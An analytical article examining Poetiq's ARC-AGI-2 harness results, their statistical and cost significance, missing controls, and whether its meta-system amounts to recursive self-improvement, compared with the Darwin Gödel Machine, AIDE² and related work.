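SOAR, the system in *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025), goes further by alternating between searching for programs and fine-tuning the model on what the search found. A search produces about 3,000 programs for a puzzle and then about 3,000 corrected versions, and a majority vote picks the answer.

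SOAR also trains on its failed programs. A program that gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle in which those outputs are right, so SOAR relabels it as a solution to that puzzle. This gives it training material from nearly every attempt. With a group of open models, SOAR solved more than half of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Poetiq couldn't train Gemini this way because Google doesn't release the model's weights.

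By the end of 2025, loops of this kind were common enough that ARC Prize treated them as the main theme of the year's progress, with Poetiq's as the top verified example. The published solver writes programs, checks them against the examples, feeds the errors back and votes on the results, and all of these steps have close precedents. The code is fairly short, and its settings fit on one page. In November 2025, Poetiq had access to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that month and which the earlier developers did not have.

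## What did the ARC-AGI-2 runs show, and how much of the gain came from the harness?

According to ARC Prize, Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the semi-private puzzles from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. This is the cleanest test of the harness so far, because the model and the benchmark were the same with and without it. Poetiq's other ARC-AGI-2 results come from its own runs, mostly on public puzzles.

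| Date | Base model | Puzzles | Accuracy | Cost per task | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, possibly with GPT-5.1 | Public | About 61% | – | Poetiq |
| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54.0% | $30.57 | ARC Prize |
| By 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Close to the Gemini 3 Pro result | About $60 | Poetiq |
| By 25 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 X-High | Public | 75% | Under $8 | Poetiq |

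("X-High" is a setting that makes GPT-5.2 reason at great length before it answers.)

The evidence for the 61% in the first row is weak. The exact figure comes from Aigazine, a news site, while The Decoder reported in November only that Poetiq's system had passed the human average of 60%. Aigazine also describes the system as a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. ARC Prize lists Gemini 3 Pro alone for the verified run, so the first two rows may describe different versions of the harness.

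### Sixteen points above what?

In its January press release, Poetiq called the 75% a "16 percentage point improvement" on the previous record, without naming that record. The earlier score is almost certainly Poetiq's own November result on the public set, allowing for rounding or a different configuration. Subtracting 16 from 75 gives 59%, close to the 60% implied by The Decoder's gain of roughly 15 points and to Aigazine's 61%. The verified 54% doesn't fit, because the gain would then be 21 points.

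Poetiq correctly compared one public-set score with another. But it had described its semi-private record earlier in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily mistake the 16 points for a gain over that record. Chollet and colleagues say that ARC Prize reports records only for the hidden sets, so neither the 75% nor the score it replaced was an official record.

The gain didn't all come from the new model, either. According to The Decoder, Poetiq changed the prompt and the code for the GPT-5.2 run but said it made no adjustments specific to the model. Both statements can be true if the changes would have helped any model. In that case, some of the 16 points came from a better harness, but nobody has published a run that would separate the harness's effect from the model's.

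ARC Prize had not finished verifying the new result at the end of 2025, according to *2025-12-25 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025), a blogger's digest and not a strong source. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, a better source by the independent researcher Johan Land (2026), reproduces the top of the verified leaderboard as of 3 February 2026. Poetiq's only entry there is still the 54% with Gemini 3 Pro.

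### Why the hidden puzzles gave a lower score

By Aigazine's figure, Poetiq scored about seven points lower on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. Contamination is the obvious possible explanation, because the public puzzles and their answers had been online since March 2025, months before Google and OpenAI released the models Poetiq used. If a model's training data included a puzzle's answer, the model could write a program that passes without solving the puzzle, and the harness could not detect this.

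Poetiq raised this problem itself in its November analysis, The Decoder reported. The company noted that many base models do much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, and it expected its own ARC-AGI-1 scores to fall for the same reason. It was more hopeful about ARC-AGI-2, where the public and semi-private sets are more closely matched. It also said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it couldn't rule out that the makers of the base models had.

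A seven-point drop is small for the field. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that the few systems with both public and private scores typically scored 10 to 20 points lower on the private puzzles. However, most of the work it reviewed used ARC-AGI-1, whose public puzzles were easier to begin with.

Chance could also explain the drop. If the harness were equally good at both sets, and each set were a random draw of 120 puzzles, a gap of seven points or more would occur about a quarter of the time.

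A drop from 61% to 54% would break ARC Prize's current three-point rule for harnesses, so presumably ARC Prize adopted the rule later, or the verified configuration scored lower than 61% on the public set.

Land's own solver relies mainly on GPT-5.2, so it gives a rough guide to how Poetiq's 75% would have changed on the hidden puzzles. It scored 76.1% in his run on the public set and 72.9% when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private one, a loss of about three points. Conditions were also less favorable in ARC Prize's run. It used a mode in which OpenAI keeps no data and the model can't run code while it thinks, and OpenAI's service was failing often at the time. GPT-5.2's public-set scores therefore don't look badly inflated. If Poetiq's 75% fell by three to seven points, the verified score would have been 68% to 72%, easily a record in December 2025. But that range is a guess based on two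 other drops, each with an error as large as the drop itself.

The semi-private score may also be contaminated, because models may have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize's evidence is that the standard ARC colours appeared unprompted in the reasoning of Gemini, the model family behind the 54%. Such training can't easily explain the harness's gain, since Gemini 3 Pro had the same training in both runs. At most, it may have made the harness more effective. If training on similar puzzles lets a model produce the right program once in ten tries, a harness that tries dozens of times can solve the puzzle.

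### A lead of eleven puzzles

The main news in December was that Poetiq had beaten Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had the previous best verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's model reasons for much longer. On one easy puzzle from the older benchmark, ARC Prize counted 96 tokens of reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 for Deep Think.

On 120 puzzles, 54% means about 65 solved and 45.1% about 54, so the lead of nine points is a lead of eleven puzzles.

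The standard error of 4.5 points on Poetiq's score comes from the formula √(p(1 − p)/120), where p is the score, and Deep Think's is the same size. The error on the difference between two independent scores is larger than the error on either one:

√(4.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.4 points

The lead is 8.9 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +22 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

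This calculation is a little unfair to Poetiq because both systems faced the same puzzles. A hard set of puzzles is hard for both, so a proper test would count only the puzzles that one system solved and the other didn't. Suppose Poetiq solved 18 that Deep Think missed, and Deep Think solved 7 that Poetiq missed. Chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 4% of the time, so the lead would look real. If the numbers were 26 and 15, the lead would still be eleven puzzles, but the probability would rise to about 12%. ARC Prize could presumably do this count, but outsiders can't because the logs of semi-private runs aren't open for inspection, as Land found with his own entry.

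Poetiq's harness did get a higher score on those 120 puzzles, but it is uncertain whether it would do so on another 120, or even on the same 120 a second time, because the models' replies vary from run to run and ARC Prize runs a harness only once.

The price comparison is also uncertain. Poetiq's release describes its cost as half of Deep Think's, and at $30.57 against $77.16 it was only 40%. But in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also cover the older benchmarks, ARC Prize describes "preview" results as unofficial and possibly incomplete. One footnote mentions provisional costs, based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, for a model that ARC Prize intended to retest after its release. That model is almost certainly Deep Think, which ARC Prize had listed as a preview, and Google could have set a quite different price for it.

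Poetiq's 75% on the public set is above the 60% that ARC Prize gives for the average person, by more than the sampling error. Poetiq's release quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that Poetiq was "exceeding the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 with gpt-5.2", though he was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI makes GPT-5.2.

It is not clear whether the verified 54% also beats the human average. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, calculates a lower average for the semi-private set, 53% at most. It divides the number of people who solved each puzzle, about 4.8 according to one of ARC Prize's charts, by the nine or ten who typically tried it. That would put Poetiq's harness about level with the average participant. The calculation is shaky, however, because Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and every puzzle with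 fewer than nine attempts raises the true average. The post's author also says they may have misread the paper.

### What the harness added

The gain over the base model is much more certain than the lead over Deep Think. With the harness, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% to 54%, which means it solved about 28 more puzzles. The standard error on this 23-point difference is 6.2 points, so the gain is nearly four standard errors, with an interval from about 11 to 35 points. The harness clearly helped, but the size of its effect is less certain.

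The harness also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $30.57, about 38 times as much. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human panel at $17 per puzzle. Each correct answer cost about $2.60 with Gemini 3 Pro alone and about $57 with the harness. The harness solved 23 more puzzles in every hundred but spent an additional $29.76 on every puzzle, so each additional correct answer cost about $129.

Here is the same comparison for all three base models. Only the first row uses verified scores from a single set.

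| Base model | Alone | With the harness | Gain | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% at $0.81 | 54% at $30.57 | 23 points | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% at $2.20 | About 54% at about $60 | About 16 points | About 27 |
| GPT-5.2 X-High | 52.9% at $1.90 | 75% at under $8 (public set) | Up to 22 points | About 4 at most |

The second row needs caution because ARC Prize was repeating Poetiq's own figures, and wrote only that the accuracy rivalled the Gemini 3 Pro version's. Still, it is useful to know that the harness worked on another company's model.

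GPT-5.2 with the harness (third row) cost about a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro with the harness. Poetiq told The Decoder that the X-High setting was probably cheaper than the lower High setting because the model reaches the right answer sooner. Without a harness, ARC Prize found that X-High cost more, at $1.90 per puzzle against $1.39 for High. But Poetiq's loop stops as soon as a program fits the examples, so a stronger model that usually finds one in the first round or two can make the harness cheaper as well as better.

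A verified run of Poetiq's GPT-5.2 version could easily have cost more than $8 per puzzle, though. Land's solver cost $19.69 per puzzle in his own run and $38.99 in ARC Prize's, and he believes failed calls caused most of the difference. Even in the cheaper run, 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed.

### Higher accuracy at lower cost

Verified figures show that Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 but also multiplied its cost by 38. This contradicts Poetiq's broader claim that its system raises accuracy and cuts cost at the same time, which TechTalks repeats as higher accuracy and lower costs "across the board". On ARC-AGI-2, the claim holds only if the system is compared with Deep Think instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

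The evidence for it comes from ARC-AGI-1, where Poetiq ran its approach with 12 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A version built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved over 40% of the puzzles for less than a cent each, according to The Decoder. Poetiq measured these scores itself on the public puzzles, where it expected to score higher than on hidden ones.

A harness can cost less than using its model directly if it makes fewer calls. A model that answers directly and uses both of its permitted attempts needs two calls per test input. Poetiq's solver instead asks the model for a program, which can answer every test input in the puzzle. If the first program fits the examples, a single solver stops after one call. If the harness averaged 1.5 calls where the direct approach takes two, it would cost a quarter less, assuming replies of similar length.

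That works when the model can solve most of the puzzles almost at once. By late 2025, ARC-AGI-1 was that easy for good models, but ARC-AGI-2 was not. On hard puzzles, the saving disappears because the loop keeps going, with several solvers running in parallel.

Poetiq also says that its systems form a new Pareto frontier. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system beats it on both accuracy and cost. Being on the frontier is less impressive than it sounds, because the highest scorer always qualifies, whatever it costs. Poetiq's verified entry qualified that way on 5 December. It also displaced Deep Think from the frontier by being more accurate and cheaper.

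### The missing control

Comparing a harness with one ordinary run of its base model does not separate the effect of organising the work from the effect of spending 38 times as much money. A fair control would give the base model the same budget but no clever organisation.

For Gemini 3 Pro, $30.57 pays for about 37 ordinary tests at $0.81 each. With two attempts per test, that gives around 75 answers for each test input. The control would submit the two most common answers.

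Taking a vote among many answers can do better or worse than making two attempts, depending on whether the model keeps repeating the same mistakes. If the model solves a puzzle 25% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, two attempts would succeed 44% of the time, while a vote among 75 answers would succeed almost every time. If it solves the puzzle 10% of the time but makes two particular mistakes 40% and 30% of the time, two attempts would succeed 19% of the time and the vote would nearly always fail.

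A second control, closer to Poetiq's method, would request the same number of Python programs, discard those that fail the examples, and choose answers by a vote among the rest, but never show the model its mistakes. The difference between its score and 54% would be the contribution of the feedback. Lee and colleagues, including Poetiq's two founders, ran this sort of control in their trip-planning study, where the control alone produced more than half of the gain. Neither Poetiq nor anyone else appears to have published an equivalent for Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Running one would cost about as much as the record run, roughly $3,700.

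Three other results help a little.

Deep Think is Google's own way of spending more on Gemini 3. It scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro at 95 times the cost, while Poetiq scored 23 points higher at 38 times the cost. So spending more doesn't guarantee a gain as large as the harness's, although the 9-point difference between them could be due to chance.

Jeremy Berman's solver from September 2025, an English-language loop using Grok 4, scored 29.4%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its total cost as $3,648, or $30.40 per puzzle, almost exactly what Poetiq's run cost. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Berman's solver without a harness, for 81 cents per puzzle. Poetiq's design may explain some of the difference between Berman's 29.4% and Poetiq's 54%, but the better base model probably explains most of it.

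Land's solver comes closest to the missing control. It collects up to 29 separate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, some produced from text, some from pictures and some from code. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then act as judges, reading all the reasoning and choosing two answers. The solver got 128 of 167 test inputs right on the public set. Land calculated that the judges' choices added seven correct inputs over a plain majority vote on the same answers, and that letting the judges combine answers into new ones added one more. Majority voting alone would therefore have solved about 120 of 167, or 72%.

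This result, reached with no judge and no feedback from one answer to the next, is close to Poetiq's 75% on the same puzzles. It isn't a pure test of repeated sampling, because it pools three models, and up to 11 of the 29 answers came from models that could run and correct their own code. It also cost more, at around $17 per puzzle without the judges, against less than $8 for Poetiq. If those costs are comparable, Poetiq's loop scored slightly higher for less than half the money.

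On the semi-private set, where the models could not run code, Land's solver still reached 72.9%. That is 20 points above GPT-5.2 X-High alone, close to the 23 points that Poetiq added to Gemini 3 Pro. Collecting many answers and choosing carefully among them seems to raise scores about as much as repeated correction does.

Land goes further and reports that iterative refinement made his solver worse, because a model that sees its earlier attempts tends to stick with them, which reduced the variety of ideas. On one puzzle, 12 of his solver's answers agreed on one wrong grid, 8 agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges picked it, but Poetiq's vote would very likely have missed it. Land couldn't afford full control runs, at about $2,400 each, so his finding about refinement rests more on his experience as a developer than on measurement. It still shows that Poetiq's 23 points can't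 simply be credited to the feedback loop.

### The record on 29 January 2026

By the time Poetiq announced its funding, 54% was no longer the highest verified score. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, six days after ARC Prize's announcement, and a more expensive version called GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

That score probably dates from around the day of the release. The programmer Simon Willison quoted ARC Prize as having verified GPT-5.2 Pro on the older benchmark that day. Vahdati and colleagues also give 54.2% as the best result in a comparison that seems to reflect the end of 2025. If the score does date from around the release, Poetiq held the verified record for about a week.

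These are the leading entries that Land lists for 3 February, five days after the funding announcement, without his own:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per task | Cheaper entry with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (High) | 54.2% | $15.72 | None |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 | GPT-5.2 Pro (High) |
| GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 | All three above |
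| GPT-5.2 (High) | 43.3% | $1.39 | None |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Medium) | 38.5% | $8.99 | GPT-5.2 (High) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 | GPT-5.2 (High) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (High) | 33.6% | $0.23 | None |

The top two entries, GPT-5.2 Pro and Poetiq's, were 0.2 points apart, or a quarter of one puzzle, so they effectively tied on accuracy. GPT-5.2 Pro cost half as much, which took Poetiq's entry off the Pareto frontier. The ordinary GPT-5.2, with no harness, came within about one point of Poetiq at a sixteenth of the cost.

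OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a score of 17.6% for the previous model, GPT-5.1, on the same benchmark. The move to GPT-5.2 therefore added 35 points, compared with the 23 points the harness added to Gemini 3 Pro.

Poetiq's release correctly dated its semi-private record to early December, but didn't mention that GPT-5.2 Pro had since beaten it. The release then cited Poetiq's 75% on the public set. Land had submitted his solver on 15 December, but ARC Prize didn't announce its 72.9% score until 3 February, so that result was not yet in the standings when Poetiq published its release.

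## What is the meta-system, and is it recursive self-improvement?

Poetiq says a meta-system designed its ARC-AGI solver. It has published the solver but only described the meta-system, so outsiders can test how well the solver works but can't check how it was designed.

Poetiq calls the process recursive self-improvement. The term fits if the meta-system also improves itself and builds better harnesses as a result. If it improves only the harnesses, it does roughly what an engineer does when trying out prompts and code, but faster. Poetiq has claimed that the meta-system improves both itself and the harnesses, but so far its published results are evidence only about the harnesses.

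### What Poetiq has said about it

The company's main statements are these:

- The meta-system chooses which models to use and what strategy to follow, and it writes the prompts and the code. *The Age of AI* adds that a finished harness can also contain data.
- It adapted to ARC-AGI using open-source models, before Google released Gemini 3.
- It saw no ARC-AGI-2 puzzles during that work.
- It produced the ARC-AGI agents "in a matter of hours", as Baluja put it in Poetiq's January press release.
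- With each problem they solve, Poetiq's agents get faster and more accurate at related problems.

If the statements about open-source models and unseen puzzles are right, the solver's 23-point gain is more impressive, because nobody would have tuned the harness to Gemini 3 Pro or to the benchmark. Presumably the meta-system practised on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which have the same format. But the published code contains only the finished solver, not the rejected versions or their scores, so it can't confirm any of this. A programmer could have written the same code by hand, and Berman and others had already written similar code.

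The published solver keeps no information from one puzzle to the next, so the claim about learning from each problem doesn't describe it. That claim may apply to other agents or to the meta-system.

"A matter of hours" presumably covers only the automated search. It can't include the months that the team spent building the meta-system.

The cost is also unclear. Some accounts say the ARC-AGI harness cost $40,000 to develop. That figure isn't in the January press release, and it is uncertain who first gave it or whether it includes salaries and failed experiments. *The Age of AI* puts the cost for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, at under $100,000. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a fair comparison would include the cost of the model that the harness calls.

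### How software can design a harness

Other researchers have published several systems that design harnesses, and they mostly follow the same procedure. Suppose a client wants software that extracts the amount due from invoices, and supplies 300 invoices with the correct amounts.

1. An LLM reads the current harness and a list of invoices it got wrong, and proposes a change. It might add an instruction about discounts, or a step that checks whether the items add up to the total.
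2. The software runs the changed harness on 200 of the invoices and records its accuracy and cost.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves. Some systems also save weaker versions, in case a later change makes them useful.
4. After many rounds, it tests the best harness on the 100 invoices it has held back.

The last step matters because a search through many candidates can select one that scored well by luck. Suppose the software tries 50 harnesses that all have a true accuracy of 50%. On 200 invoices, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the top harness will score about 58% on average, although it is no better than the others. Poetiq asks clients for only a few hundred examples, so this is a real risk for its method, and it can control that risk only with examples that the search never uses.

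DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford, automates part of this procedure. The developer specifies a program's steps and each step's inputs and outputs. An optimizer, which is a separate piece of software, then searches for better instructions and for worked examples to put in the prompts. The optimizer stays the same no matter how many programs it improves.

*metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) adds a meta-optimizer that rewrites the optimizer's own prompts to suit a task, then looks for a good way to combine several optimizers. It uses the cheap GPT-4o-mini for the task, GPT-4o for most of the optimizers, and the more capable o1 for the meta-optimizer, which makes far fewer calls.

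Across four tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 41% when told to reason step by step, 47% with DSPy's best optimizer and 53% with metaTextGrad. metaTextGrad clearly did best at sorting words (65% against 58% for the next best method) and completing sequences of brackets (37% against 26%). Simpler methods did better on the other two tests, graduate-level science and abstract algebra. Improving the optimizer can evidently help, but here it helped on only half the tasks. People had also designed the meta-optimizer, which never changed.

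### Three processes with one name

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions. For Poetiq, it helps to separate three processes by what has changed when each one ends.

| What gets better | Example | Poetiq's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The solver corrects a program for one puzzle | Anyone can see this in the published code |
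| A harness | DSPy finds better prompts for a program | The solver works, and Poetiq says that the meta-system built it |
| The harness-builder | metaTextGrad rewrites an optimizer | Poetiq claims this, but has not published a comparison of old and new versions |

Refining an answer improves that answer but makes no lasting improvement to the system that produced it. Some researchers still call this process self-improvement. In *AREX* (2026), a research agent drafts an answer and gives it a confidence score. If the score is too low, an "outer self-improvement loop" either continues the research or restarts it.

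A client can use a refined harness on new problems, but refining it doesn't improve the search for better harnesses. If the system that builds the harnesses hasn't changed, the tenth will be no easier to build than the first.

Only refining the harness-builder could make later improvements come faster. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses this distinction to define recursive improvement, in which the means of improving also get better, so gains can compound. It calls whatever rewrites the harness a "meta-harness". For improvement to be recursive in the full sense, the meta-harness must be part of the system it improves. In the campaign the paper describes, the meta-harness was a team of people.

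Poetiq's ARC-AGI scores can't show whether the meta-system meets this standard. They measure how good one harness is, and a fixed meta-system, an improving one or a talented programmer could each have produced that harness.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Two published experiments come closer to an answer because they tested an improved system in the role of improver.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any interesting change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

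Their system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a harness that gives the model two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. The agent's job is to fix bugs in software. Its harness is also software, so the researchers could ask the agent to improve that too.

Each of the 80 rounds on this task works as follows:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants.
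2. The base model studies logs of the parent's work and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents face 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

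The agents' best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks. The useful changes were fairly ordinary. One let the agent replace a few lines without rewriting the whole file, and another had it make several attempts and ask a model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that Poetiq's evidence lacks. They kept the archive and the testing but had the original, simple agent do all the rewriting. That version reached 39%, so 19 of the 30 points gained came without improving the agent that did the rewriting. The other 11 came from letting better agents do it.

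On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score was 14% at the start, 28% with the fixed improver and 38% with the full system. Those scores come from 50 tasks, so the difference between the fixed improver and the full system is five tasks, which could easily be luck. The gap on SWE-bench is about 2.2 standard errors if both scores come from 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%.

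This is decent evidence that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents. It isn't evidence of acceleration, because beating a very basic improver doesn't show that each generation improves on the last by as much as before. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the agents change the base model or the rule for choosing parents.

### Weco's AIDE²

Weco AI, which builds research agents, first published its AIDE² experiment on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues give the full account in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

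AIDE² consists of two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as making a machine-learning model more accurate. It edits the code and tests the result until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. Each rewritten agent *a* gets a grade:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r(t)

Here T is the number of tasks, and r(t) is the score of the agent's solution to task t on data the agent never sees. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade.

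Two features of this design guard against false progress. The research agent works with one set of scores and the outer loop judges it on another, so overfitting the visible scores doesn't help. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on the visible scores. Every version also gets the same budget, so none can win by using more resources.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

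| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Agent built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests (rating) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions (percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four evaluations. Its lead over the human-built agent is large on ALE-Bench but within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The seemingly large improvement in forecasting comes from only three runs on one task.

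Much of the gain probably came from organizing the agent's work better. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final one used a short summary, which cut the typical prompt to about a fiftieth of its length on two of the benchmarks. The final agent also tried several approaches in parallel before committing to one. At least one new mechanism, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent picked.

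One of the changes in the final agent was a patch that stopped a scoring script from crashing on every case when a single case failed. Some of the rise in the grade may therefore reflect fairer scoring rather than greater ability, though the patch can't explain the results on the four outside benchmarks.

Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every proposal in the main run. This improver never changed, so the run doesn't show that it got better. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they also didn't come closer together as the run went on.

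Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and, for comparison, put the human-built agent in charge of an identical loop. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting research agent.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, which might mean that the evolved agent learns faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The best evidence so far is that software can build a research agent about as good at improving agents as the one people built, but nobody has shown that the software-built agent goes on to do better.

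### Poetiq's "self-optimizing optimizer"

In August 2026 Poetiq unveiled a "self-optimizing optimizer", according to *Welcome to August 8, 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop. This meta-system reportedly upgrades its own harnesses, prompts and code but doesn't change the models' weights. Poetiq reportedly claimed that, without human intervention, the system achieved the best results on six benchmarks it had not seen before.

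If that is accurate, Poetiq has moved from refining harnesses to refining the system that builds them. The idea is plausible, and others are pursuing it too. In *AEvo*, one model proposes solutions while a second reads the record of past attempts and edits the procedure the first one uses. *AEvo* reports a 26% relative improvement over the strongest rival method.

The six good scores show that the meta-system builds good harnesses for unfamiliar tasks, which is commercially valuable. But they don't show that optimizing itself helped, which is the new part of the claim. To show that, Poetiq would have to run the older meta-system on the same six benchmarks with the same models and budget. The newsletter's one-sentence summary doesn't mention such a comparison.

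### The dispute over the term

In 1965, long before LLMs, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" back to this idea and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it.

The term "recursive self-improvement" now also covers AI that helps develop the next AI model. Salvaggio describes a November 2026 report on progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic is using AI to improve the base models themselves, which Poetiq doesn't do.

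The most common objection to calling harness work recursive self-improvement is that the model's weights stay fixed. For *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early program that used GPT-4 to rewrite its own code, including the code that did the rewriting. They wrote that this was not full recursive self-improvement because the language model didn't change. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a method that does change the model. The model searches for better ways to organise several copies of itself, then trains on the results, and the retrained model runs the next search.

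I find this objection too strict if it makes weights the definition, and Poetiq has a reasonable reply to it.

A system's abilities depend on both its model and its harness, so a system whose harness rewrites itself is still changing part of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes to the harness alone more than doubled the score.

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) proposes testing whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent it improves, which doesn't depend on model weights. The system Poetiq described in August would pass this test. The process that built the ARC-AGI solver would pass only if the meta-system was rewriting itself at the time, which Poetiq has claimed but not documented.

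Yuan also asks whether the standard for improvement comes from outside the agent. For Poetiq it does, because the client supplies the examples and the right answers. Critics see this human role as a reason not to use the term "recursive self-improvement". In Der Spiegel (2026), a sceptic named Yang says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. The second objection applies less to ARC-AGI, where comparing grids is enough to check a result, than to tasks without clear answers.

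A possible plateau is a more serious problem for the larger claims. A harness can't draw on ideas that its base model never produces, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own system. Poetiq can switch to a better model, but then Google or OpenAI has supplied the improvement.

A system that keeps whatever scores higher will also stall once it has learned everything the test can measure, as the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains. A system tested on a client's 300 invoices would probably stall quite soon. The Cambridge team's remedy is to keep changing the test. The team's post *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) says that where such systems level off depends mainly on how good they are and how well people measure improvement.

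*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from September, finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration. Wen doesn't count repeated optimization alone as recursive improvement. By that standard, Poetiq has demonstrated automated harness design, but not the recursive self-improvement it says it is building.

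### How to measure whether gains build on each other

A convincing test would compare how well three successive versions of the meta-system improve a harness, where each version built the next. All three would get the same base models, budget, simple starting harness and set of new tasks. The harnesses they build would then be scored on hidden examples.

If version 2 builds better harnesses than version 1, self-improvement has helped once. Whether it continues depends on the size of the next step. Suppose the first step adds *g* points and each later step adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed

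g / (1 − r)

Let *r* be the ratio of each gain to the one before it. If the first gain is 10 points and *r* is 0.5, the system will gain at most 20 points in total, however long it runs. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them, such as the limits of the base model or the maximum score. Estimating *r* requires at least three versions of the system, and no published experiment on harnesses has measured it well.

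Such a test needs many runs because luck affects both the search and the scoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the normal variation between runs, an experimenter needs about 16 runs per version. The ignition test had three. AIDE² took eight days to complete about 100 steps. At that rate, 32 runs of 50 steps would take around 128 days one after another, though a company with enough money could run them in parallel. Poetiq could make the test cheaper by using small models and short tasks.

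### What this means for safety tests and compute rules

A harness can make a model more capable without further training, even after its maker has finished testing it for dangerous abilities. Better puzzle-solving is harmless, but the same methods work on programming, which includes finding and exploiting security flaws.

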